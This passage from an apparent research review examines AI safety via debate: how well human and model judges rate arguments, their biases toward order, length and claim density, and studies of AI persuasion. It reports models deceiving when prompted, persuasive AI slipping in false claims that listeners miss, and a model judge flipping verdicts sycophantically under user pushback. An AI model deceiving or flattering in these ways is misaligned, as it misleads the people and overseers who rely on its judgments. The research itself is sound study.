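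The experiment is small and has one weak judge, so the ordering is better supported than the exact sizes. It also depends on current models lying convincingly when a prompt tells them to. The results are averaged over questions, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well, since a single successful deception might cause serious harm.

### Persuasiveness as a proxy

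Persuasiveness is much easier to measure than informativeness, because experimenters can measure it from the judge's verdicts or stated beliefs without knowing the ground truth. It would be useful if persuasiveness could serve as a proxy for informativeness.

The average win rate across all debaters doesn't measure how well the judge performs. Each debate has one winner and one loser, so the average is 50% even if the judge chooses at random. The win rate of debaters assigned the correct answer is informative, but it is just the judge's accuracy, and computing it requires knowing the correct answers.

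Changes in belief are more promising. Let $p_0$ be the judge's probability for the claim before the debate and $p$ the probability afterwards. If the judge's final beliefs are perfectly calibrated, informativeness equals the average of

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

This formula doesn't use the ground truth. It measures how far the judge's belief moved in either direction. For the earlier example, where belief moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, it gives the correct 0.28 bits. For the overconfident judge who moves to 0.99 or 0.01, it gives 0.92 bits, although that judge's expected score fell by 0.34. The formula is exact for a calibrated judge but overstates the gain for an overconfident one, so an experimenter has to score verdicts against the truth to find out which kind of judge they have.

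A third possible proxy is the debaters' general skill at persuasion, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues found to go with higher judge accuracy in debates. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues looked for the same pattern by comparing each agent's average success at persuading the judge with its agent score difference. More persuasive agents had a larger truth advantage in all four versions of debate, and also when the judge read a single argument. In consultancy, the relationship was positive in two versions and negative in the other two. The comparison can't show that persuasive skill caused the difference, because it covered only five agents and the more persuasive ones may also have been better at mathematics. But it does show that a proxy that works in debate may fail in consultancy, even with the same judge and questions. Persuasiveness can therefore serve as a proxy only after someone has checked,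 using questions with known answers, that better persuaders gain more from defending the truth with that judge and protocol.

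## Rating arguments when there is no known right answer

Many arguments are about questions of policy or values that have no known right answer, such as whether governments should ban payday loans. Researchers who rate arguments on these questions can compare a rating only with other people's ratings.

Researchers collect ratings in two ways. In *absolute scoring*, a rater reads one argument and gives it a score, for example from 1 (low) to 3 (high). In *pairwise comparison*, a rater reads two arguments on the same topic and picks the better one.

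Absolute scoring is quick, but raters use scales differently. One person's 2 may be another's 3, and a rater may treat the step from 1 to 2 as larger than the step from 2 to 3, which makes averages hard to interpret. Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, prefer pairwise comparison because untrained raters can choose between two texts without agreeing on what a 2 means. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since 64 arguments on one topic form 2,016 pairs.

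### From pairwise wins to a ranking

A list of which argument beat which is not yet a ranking, partly because raters contradict each other. The usual solution is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each argument $i$ a positive number $\gamma_i$, called its merit, and assumes that a rater will prefer $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

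A computer then searches for the merits that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

Suppose 15 raters compare three arguments. A beats B 10 times out of 15, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. Merits of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, because 4/(4+2) and 2/(2+1) both equal 10/15, and 4/(4+1) equals 12/15. Only the ratios matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well.

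If raters prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at odds of 2 to 1, the model implies odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, so experimenters can skip most pairs. Gienapp and colleagues tested this on an older dataset in which five people had compared every pair of arguments on each topic. Using 14% of those judgments, they produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the ranking from the full set.

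This works only if the arguments lie on a single scale. If raters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 10 to 5, the model would give all three the same merit and predict a 50% chance of either argument being preferred in every pair. Merits are also relative, so the best of ten poor arguments still gets the highest merit.

*Elo ratings*, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, are closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. Their usual modern form uses the same formula on a logarithmic scale, where 400 points represent a tenfold difference in merit, so A would be 120 points above B and 241 above C. Chess organisers update the ratings after each game, and the winner gains more points if the win was unexpected. Elo ratings therefore depend on the order of the games, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the comparisons at once.

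### Two collections of human ratings

Gienapp and colleagues used this method to build the Webis-ArgQuality-20 dataset. They took texts on 20 topics from online debate sites, discarded those that crowd workers said contained no argument, and kept 1,271. Workers then compared pairs of arguments, choosing separately the text with the better logical structure (logical quality), the one with the better style of speech (rhetorical quality), and the one that would be more useful in a debate (dialectical quality). One worker judged each pair on each kind of quality, and the 41,859 judgments cost about $806.

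Texts that did well on one of the three kinds of quality tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.63. People who reason well may also write well, or the workers may have formed one overall impression and used it to answer all three questions.

Gretz, Friedman and colleagues at IBM (2019) used absolute scoring but reduced the scale to yes or no. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, they collected 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, none longer than 210 characters. Ten raters judged whether they would recommend that a friend use each argument, unchanged, in a speech on that side of the topic, whatever their own opinion. An argument's score is the share of raters who said yes, with more weight for raters who usually agree with others. As an argument for banning payday loans, "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt" scored 1, while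 "i think the same as you, they should ban" scored 0.09.

Scoring arguments and comparing them in pairs give similar results when the difference in quality is large. Gretz and colleagues asked raters to compare pairs of arguments that already had scores, and left out pairs on which fewer than 70% of the raters agreed. When the scores differed by more than 0.75, the raters' choice always matched the scores, but fewer than 1% of pairs were that far apart. When the scores differed by 0.25 or less, the choice matched for 66% of pairs. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues also found the two methods consistent on an earlier, smaller IBM dataset.

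### How much raters agree, and what a model can match

Individual raters agree very little about argument quality. In the larger IBM dataset, the average kappa between raters was only 0.12. The raters also had to say which side each argument supported, and their average kappa on that question was 0.83, so carelessness doesn't explain their disagreement about quality.

Averaging over several raters gives a more stable score. Gretz and colleagues randomly split each argument's ten ratings into two groups of five and calculated a score from each group. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.42.

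This figure makes it possible to estimate how well any model could do. Suppose each rating consists of an opinion that all raters share, plus noise that is independent from rater to rater. If two single ratings have a correlation of $r_1$, the averages of two groups of $n$ ratings have a correlation of

$$r_n=\frac{n\,r_1}{1+(n-1)\,r_1}$$

A model that predicted the shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{r_n}$ with the average of $n$ ratings. Starting from 0.42 for groups of five, the formulas give these approximate values for the IBM data:

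| Ratings averaged | Correlation with a second group of the same size | Correlation for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The estimate of 0.13 for single raters is close to the kappa of 0.12 that Gretz and colleagues measured. A model with a correlation of 0.77 with the ten-rater scores would match everything the raters have in common, so a better judge of arguments could score higher only by luck. No such estimate is possible for Webis-ArgQuality-20, because only one worker judged each pair and it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

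The calculation also treats all disagreement between raters as noise. On payday loans, one rater may care most about protecting borrowers and another about leaving people free to borrow, and each may apply their standard consistently. The average rating then reflects neither standard, and a model could match one group of raters closely while agreeing poorly with the average.

### GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 against experts and students

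*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of human ratings with those of two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both long out of date. It used the 320 arguments that three experts had rated for Wachsmuth and colleagues. Students with no background in the subject also rated them, and the models were asked for the same kinds of ratings, on a scale from 1 to 3.

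The measure of agreement was *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is interpreted like kappa but can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. The experts' alpha was 0.40 and the students' was 0.37. The students' figure is somewhat inflated because, when an argument had more than three ratings, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three that agreed best.

Each model rated every argument at least three times, and its ratings agreed with each other far more than different people's ratings did. Alpha was between 0.73 and 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and as high as 0.99 for PaLM 2. But the model figures compare one model with itself, at a setting that limits how much its answers vary, while the human figures compare different people. A person who rated the same argument three times in a row would probably be consistent too. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that repeated runs of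 a model can substitute for separate raters.

The comparison between models and people used only the arguments that all three experts, or all three students, had rated the same. The experts agreed unanimously on the overall quality of 134 arguments. The models' agreement with people was moderate on most dimensions, and PaLM 2's highest alpha was 0.71. GPT-3.5 systematically disagreed with the experts about whether an argument offered enough support for its conclusion. These figures can't be compared with the experts' alpha of 0.40 with one another, because that calculation included arguments they rated differently. Unanimous cases are probably the easiest to rate, so a model's agreement with people across all the arguments might well be lower.

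They also found that adding PaLM 2's ratings to the experts' could raise the group's alpha, and recommended using models as extra raters. However, adding one run lowered alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, and alpha rose to 0.50 only when the group included five runs. The runs agreed closely with each other, so adding more would raise alpha even if none agreed any better with the experts.

### Replacing one annotator in a set of debate speeches

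*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people rate whole speeches, which average about 600 words. The 631 opening speeches came from an evaluation of Project Debater, a system IBM built to debate people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and older automated systems produced the rest, in some cases by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 on how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to 23 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, GPT-4.1 and Claude.

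Researchers used a replace-one-annotator test to see whether a model could take a person's place. For every pair of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, they measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The average over all pairs shows how well people agree with each other. The researchers then replaced each member of a pair in turn with a model and measured its agreement with the remaining person on the same speeches. If the model's average is as high as the human average, the model agrees with a typical rater as well as another person does.

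Some models passed, and Qwen-72B agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other. This is possible because individual raters are noisy, which also makes the test easier to pass. In the IBM data on short arguments, the correlation between two raters is about 0.13. A model whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.36 with the raters' shared opinion would also have a correlation of 0.13 with a single rater (0.36 × 0.36), provided its errors were unrelated to the rater's. The raters of the speeches may have agreed more closely, which would make the test harder, but a model could still pass without predicting the shared opinion well.

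Sternlicht and colleagues therefore added a second measure, *Kendall's tau*, which shows how similarly two judges rank the speeches. They compared each model's ranking with the ranking from the average of all 15 human scores. Larger models generally did better, but o3, one of the most advanced models in the experiment, did relatively badly.

Kappa and tau sometimes disagreed because strong models ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as people but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human debaters an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches written by GPT-2, a much older language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below what people gave them. Kappa falls when a model scores more harshly than human judges, but tau depends only on the order. As a result, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher kappa but a lower tau than the 70-billion-parameter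 version. If an experimenter accepted every speech that scored 3 or more, a harsh model would reject speeches that people accept, even if it ranked them all in the same order.

One explanation they suggest is that strong models distinguish more sharply between good and bad speeches. Another is that averaging 15 human scores smooths out individual extremes. Averaging can explain why few speeches have an extreme human score, but it doesn't change the overall mean, so it can't explain a gap of nearly two points on one group of speeches.

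In a final experiment, five of the best model judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those by the expert debaters. No people rated the new speeches, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed. The models may have been responding to the neat paragraphs and clear structure of the GPT-4.1 speeches, since the experts' speeches were transcripts of people talking. The models had agreed with people about speeches by human debaters and by systems from 2021 or earlier, but this is weak evidence that they would agree about text from modern models, which a judge in an AI debate has to read.

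### Twelve open models and 13,952 pairs

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, repeated the pairwise comparisons in Webis-ArgQuality-20 with 12 language models whose weights are public. The models had 7 billion to 104 billion parameters, and some already had newer versions. For each of 13,952 pairs and each kind of quality, every model answered "A", "B" or "Tie" three times under each of three kinds of prompt, and the majority answer counted. Ocampo and colleagues then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the answers and compared the resulting rankings with those from the human choices.

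The best results came from Llama-70B when its prompt included three examples with human answers. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which it calls moderate agreement. But random answers score 0.286 on the same measure, and always answering "A" scores over 0.4. On the usual kappa, both would score about 0, so 0.493 is less impressive than it looks. The table shows averages over the three kinds of quality.

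| Judge | Same answer as the human | Reported kappa | Rank correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35.8% | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| Always "A" | 46.9% | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Olmo2-7B, with examples | 44.5% | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Llama-70B, with examples | 52.9% | 0.49 | 0.48 |

On single pairs, Llama-70B was only 6 percentage points better than always answering "A". Its ranking of the arguments was still much closer to the human ranking than any produced by a judge that ignores the content, because each argument takes part in many comparisons and errors on individual pairs partly cancel out. Olmo2-7B had a reported kappa of 0.40, but its ranking had almost no relation to the human ranking. It chose "B" too often, which matched the human answer in many pairs without distinguishing good arguments from bad.

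Llama-70B did equally well on logic, rhetoric and dialectic. It may be equally good at judging all three, or a general impression of each argument may affect all its answers, as it did for the crowd workers. The prompts contained no instruction to ignore the other kinds of quality when rating one.

The large models agreed with each other much more than with people. Merits from Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.83 with those from Llama-70B but only 0.46 with those from the human choices. The models may share preferences that people don't have. But if the human choices are noisy, two accurate models would also agree with each other more than with those choices. A second human answer for each pair would help to separate these explanations, but the dataset doesn't include one.

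### Agreement, shared errors and truth

A model whose ratings match people's can predict how similar people would rate similar arguments, which is useful for replacing human raters. But as with verdicts on debates, agreement doesn't prove accuracy, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the raters will match them better than one that doesn't.

Length may be an example. In Webis-ArgQuality-20, quality scores correlate with text length at about 0.64, but the correlation falls to between 0.28 and 0.37 among texts of more than 100 words. Gienapp and colleagues think much of the correlation is justified, because a very short text has little room for a claim and a reason. But if some workers chose the longer text without reading both, a model that favoured length for no good reason would get credit for matching them.

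Using more raters doesn't solve this problem. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from one rater to another, but a mistake that most raters make becomes part of the shared opinion a model is supposed to match. The weighting in the IBM data could make the problem worse. A rater's weight is their average agreement with other raters, so someone who regularly noticed flaws the others missed would count for less.

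A judge could not work out which side is right even from perfect quality ratings. The IBM raters judged how well an argument would serve one side in a speech, and they were supposed to ignore which side they favoured. Both sides of a question can have excellent arguments, even when only one answer is correct. In the Pashkov debate, for example, a rater would have had good reason to call debater B's opening quotation a strong argument, although B's answer was wrong.

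## Features of an argument that sway people and models

A rating of a whole argument doesn't show which features the rater responded to. A long argument full of statistics might win because of its length, its statistics or its reasoning. To separate these, experimenters change one feature, hold the rest fixed and measure how often the verdict changes. If a question has two possible answers and the feature has no bearing on which is right, then whenever changing the feature changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. This method can therefore expose mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer.

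### Speaking order

The effect of order is easy to isolate with a model judge, because it can read the same two texts in both orders without remembering the first reading. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper on MT-Bench, an early test of model judges, reported that verdicts depended on an answer's position, its length and whether the judge had written it. Position still affects newer judges.

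*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 models compare every pair of answers in both orders. The paper's test, SAGE, has an easy version, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard version, with all six answers from one model. The hard version is closer to training, where a judge compares several attempts by the same model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reversed the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to tempt judges into choosing the worse answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reversed the order of two AI advocates' arguments in real appeal cases.

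| Judge | Material | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | SAGE, easy and hard | 7% and 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | SAGE, easy and hard | 14% and 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAGE, easy and hard | 22% and 57% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | LLMBar | 32% |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | LLMBar | 12% to 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Appeal cases | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | Appeal cases | 14% to 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Appeal cases | 16% to 18% |
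| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | Appeal cases | 58% |

The SAGE figures include verdicts that changed from a preference to a tie or the reverse. The paper's abstract reports inconsistent verdicts from both Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the table.

Some of these verdicts would have changed without the swap, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suttle and Lillis checked this by running each judge repeatedly on the facts of a case with no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree on at most 6% of trials (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). Reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts. GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort gave its usual verdict 89% of the time,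 so two runs could disagree on up to 20% of trials by chance, and reversing the order changed only 14% of its verdicts. Order clearly affects some judges, but for others this test can't distinguish the effect of order from ordinary inconsistency.

SAGE also measures how close a judge's preferences come to a consistent ranking. The judge compares six answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, which takes 30 verdicts. The score is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking consistent, with ties allowed. On the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts needed 4.1 changes on average. Its verdict depended on the order for 25% of the 15 pairs, and each of those pairs needs at least one change, so they account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1. Nearly all of this judge's contradictions therefore involved the order, which leaves only about 0.3 changes for circular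 preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Order is harder to test in people, because someone who has already read a debate can't judge it afresh in the other order. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different graduate students, whose verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones. These figures combine order effects with ordinary disagreement between people. Feng and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro only with itself, so the figures don't show that people are less consistent than the model.

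In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a short detective story and chose between two suspects. Two language models accused different suspects over three speeches each. People identified the true culprit 63% of the time when the correct accusation came first and 41% when it came second, so they chose the first speaker's suspect about 60% of the time either way. However, the order was fixed for each story, with the correct accusation first in two stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point gap might partly reflect which stories were easier.

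*When Order Matters* (2026) found a first-speaker advantage among models that debate to reach a joint answer. When a strong model debated with two weaker ones, it had more influence if it spoke first than if it spoke last, and the group's answers were more accurate.

### Length

Yang and colleagues tested whether judges favour longer answers by adding the same harmless, uninformative text to answers. Their measure of bias towards longer answers was 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. Stronger judges were less susceptible to padding, as they were to order, but none was immune.

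Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in their detective debates to be longer, and estimated that this moved people's verdicts towards that side by about 11 percentage points. The estimate was not statistically significant by itself, and the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of length.

They made three other changes in separate versions of the debates: repeating information introduced early on, adding logical fallacies and adding jargon. Across the four changes, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is relative to a neutral debate, so a side does about 17 points better when its own arguments are rewritten than when its opponent's are.

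The experiment's design probably makes the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody could object to a new fallacy or point out that the jargon was empty. Debate is supposed to rely on such objections. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to unanswered rhetoric, but it did not test whether they would still be susceptible after a good rebuttal.

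Length also seems to matter in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people and AI systems try to change strangers' views on British policy in text chats. The AI systems moved those views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, did. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds.

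The debaters then returned after about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The AI still led by 4.1 points, but when the experimenters limited it to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead fell to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. These limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, although speed should matter less to a judge who reads a finished transcript.

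### Density of factual claims

The number of claims in an argument seems to matter more than the number of words. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both in one statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness and the number of accurate claims for 75%, which suggests that false claims helped too.

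*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, had 19 models talk to 76,977 people and randomly assigned each conversation a strategy. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than telling the model only to be persuasive, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

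Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points in persuasion. The instruction to use facts was randomly assigned, so we can conclude that it made the models more persuasive, but it may have changed more than the number of claims. Across strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so its size is very uncertain.

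In the 2025 experiments, the prompting and training methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. The 2026 results are more mixed. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Dense information can be accurate, but listeners were poor at noticing when it was false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up".

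Neither study had an opponent or a known right answer. Both measured opinions, which later moved back toward where they started. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A debate judge gives a verdict immediately, when the effect is largest, but also hears from an opponent who has a reason to check the claims. If both sides have the same word limit, the opponent may not have room to answer every claim, since refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it.

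Model judges differ in how they respond to the number of arguments. Suttle and Lillis counted the separate arguments in each legal submission. The submission with more arguments won 59% of the time when Qwen3-8B with reasoning was the judge, but only 43% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro with a small reasoning budget was the judge. The submissions had different authors, so other features may explain these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments as an advocate, 4.3 on average, while GPT-5.1 made 3.8 and was more persuasive.

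### Expressed confidence and apparent sources

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues counted intensifying words such as "certainly" and hedges such as "perhaps". The AI used fewer of both than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them did not reduce its advantage. After an earlier experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues had partly attributed a model's advantage over human persuaders to emphatic language. Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's success against the debaters, but it could still help when two sides make equally good claims. Testing this would require changing only the confident or hedging words while keeping an argument's claims the same, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not do. Suttle and Lillis did not vary confidence separately either, so their results don't show whether it sways model judges in such cases.

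The evidence that sources matter to people is better, since the students in the experiment by Hahn and colleagues gave more weight to findings from a better source. Jargon is a weaker signal because any debater can use it. Liu and colleagues added technical or legal language to one side's speeches without adding reasons, and estimated a shift of 7 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

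In court, a precedent is the closest equivalent to an authoritative source. Across all the model judges Suttle and Lillis tested, submissions that opened with a precedent had about 26% higher odds of winning than those that opened with the text of the law. But submissions whose main argument was a precedent had about 22% lower odds of winning than those that relied mainly on the text. Neither figure isolates the effect of citing an authority, because an advocate can cite a strong precedent only if one exists.

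### Resemblance to the judge's own writing

A model judge may favour text it wrote itself, which researchers call *self-preference*, or text by a closely related model. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure self-preference, because that answer may be better. Looking only at questions the judge got wrong introduces another problem, because these questions are probably hard for that model and it might accept anyone's wrong answer to them.

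*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to separate a judge's self-preference from its difficulty with the questions. For each question the judge got wrong, the experimenter compares how strongly it favours its own wrong answer with how strongly it favours a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Only the difference counts as self-preference. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answers to correct ones 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answers to correct ones 35% of the time. Its self-preference is then 5 percentage points, and the other 35 points are attributed to difficulty with the questions.

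*Who Judges Matters* cites studies that found a preference for related models even after adjusting for quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judge's own or another's also biases verdicts, in both directions, so experimenters need to control what the judge is told about authorship as well as the text itself.

If both debaters are copies of one model, the judge's preference for that model's style should not give either an advantage. The preference is a greater risk in open consultancy, where a judge related to the adviser might accept too many of its answers. The closest equivalent in people is probably confirmation bias, a preference for arguments that fit what the judge already believes, though that bias concerns opinions more than style.

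### Swapping advocates in real court cases

Suttle and Lillis also measured the combined effect of all these features by changing the advocate. They chose 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates, each writing several arguments for both sides of every case. In each trial, a model judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. They ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judges, counting the same model with more or less reasoning as two judges.

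Because chance decided which advocate argued which side, the merits of the cases can't explain why one advocate won more often overall. If two advocates win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ trials against each other, the judge's *persuadability* is

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

This is how far the more successful advocate's win rate is above 50%. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The 71% figure comes from the paper's text, but the highest value in its table corresponds to 70%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

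The averages slightly exaggerate the effect, because the formula treats whichever advocate won more often as the stronger. Each pair met about 100 times before each judge in each version of the experiment. Over that many trials, a judge who decided by coin toss would have an average persuadability of about 0.04, with the luckier advocate winning 54% of the time. The 58% at the bottom of the range is not far above that level, but the 90% is too high for chance to explain.

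Stronger advocates might win by finding better legal points or by presenting the same points better. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had models argue against copies of themselves and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%, although only one result was statistically significant by itself. Legal content therefore makes some difference. But the stronger advocates' advantage hardly shrank when every advocate received the summaries, which suggests that presentation or the ability to develop a point also matters.

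Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the argument in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

### When a judge should respond to advocacy

A judge who never responded to arguments would gain nothing from a debate. A change of mind is justified when an argument supplies a fact, an objection or a step of reasoning that the judge had missed. It is a fault when the judge is swayed only because the same content is longer, comes first or sounds more expert. The court study can't fully separate justified changes from faulty ones, because competent judges had disagreed on its cases and a better argument may have deserved to win.

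Low persuadability isn't always a sign of good judgment either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of any judge, but reversing the order of the arguments changed 58% of its verdicts. In a separate test, Suttle and Lillis asked the judges for a verdict on the facts alone, then showed them one argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time. It had seemed hard to persuade only because it couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was better. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less than 20% of the time, which suggests they relied more on their own analysis.

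Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger reasoning budget, changed its verdict 11% of the time when it read the facts and the opposing argument in a fresh prompt. It changed its verdict 55% of the time when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The argument was no stronger in the second case, so the additional changes are hard to defend.

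When the right answer is known, an experimenter can check whether skilled advocacy makes judges more accurate. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, and a stronger debater can raise or lower this by 20 points. The judge will be right 95% of the time when the stronger debater defends the true answer and 55% when it defends the false one. If the experimenter assigns sides at random, accuracy still averages 75%, so the average doesn't show the effect of skill.

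Real courts don't assign advocates at random. Suttle (2026) warns in *Judge Dread?* that persuadable AI judges would favour whoever can afford the best advocate, but adds that nobody knows whether human judges are any less persuadable. Using copies of one model as both debaters removes most of the difference in skill, but on some questions a false answer may still be easier to argue for than the true one.

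### What the usual corrections leave uncorrected

*Order swapping* means collecting a verdict in both orders and averaging the results. This cancels a steady preference for the first or second argument. But if the verdict flips, the judge has effectively given no answer, and discarding those cases leaves an easier set of questions. Swapping also doesn't correct a bias toward features of the argument itself, since a judge who always chooses the longer text will do so in both orders. In a debate with rebuttals, the experimenter can't simply reverse the transcript, because a reply would then come before the speech it answers. The New York debates avoided part of this problem by having both sides write each round at the same time.

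*Length limits* prevent a debater from winning by volume, which matters especially in training, where critiques may grow longer. They don't control how many claims a debater fits into the space or whether the claims are true. Even when limited to human length, the AI in the 2026 persuasion study was as effective as the coached debaters. A strict limit can also hurt an honest debater whose explanation needs more room than the false claim it answers. Models follow limits only loosely, so Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted each model's length target daily to keep its average near the debaters'.

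A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for the judge. Feng and colleagues had models write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, so that the criteria wouldn't change between comparisons. Contradictions between the two answer orders fell by 16%, and violations of a consistent ranking fell by 11%. For a judge that contradicts itself on 25% of pairs, a 16% reduction would still leave about 21%. A fixed rubric can also be a bad one, for example if it rewards detail and therefore length. *Who Judges Matters* cites a study in which judges favored related models even when scoring answers against a rubric.

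These corrections mostly make a judge more consistent. Across the 13 models in SAGE, the less consistent judges also made more errors on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89). But consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because a judge can be perfectly consistent and still always prefer the side that makes more claims.

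## How people decide debates

In early experiments, reading a debate didn't help people find the right answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported one such result in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 writers to read stories, mostly science fiction of about 5,000 words, and argue for particular answers to questions about them. Each question had a correct answer and an incorrect one that had fooled hurried readers or that careful readers considered the most tempting. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus up to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, even if it was false.

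The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on their screens. They saw only the story for some questions, the story and both sides' excerpts for others, and the story, excerpts and arguments for the rest. The excerpts made judges more accurate, and judges did best when they had the excerpts without the arguments.

The writers had worked independently, so neither side answered the other. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need rebuttals, and added them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers attacked the existing arguments and supplied further excerpts. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a trial group, gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, with up to five minutes for each. They could abstain, and the scoring made abstaining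 the better choice if they were less than 60% sure.

| What judges had besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening excerpts | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
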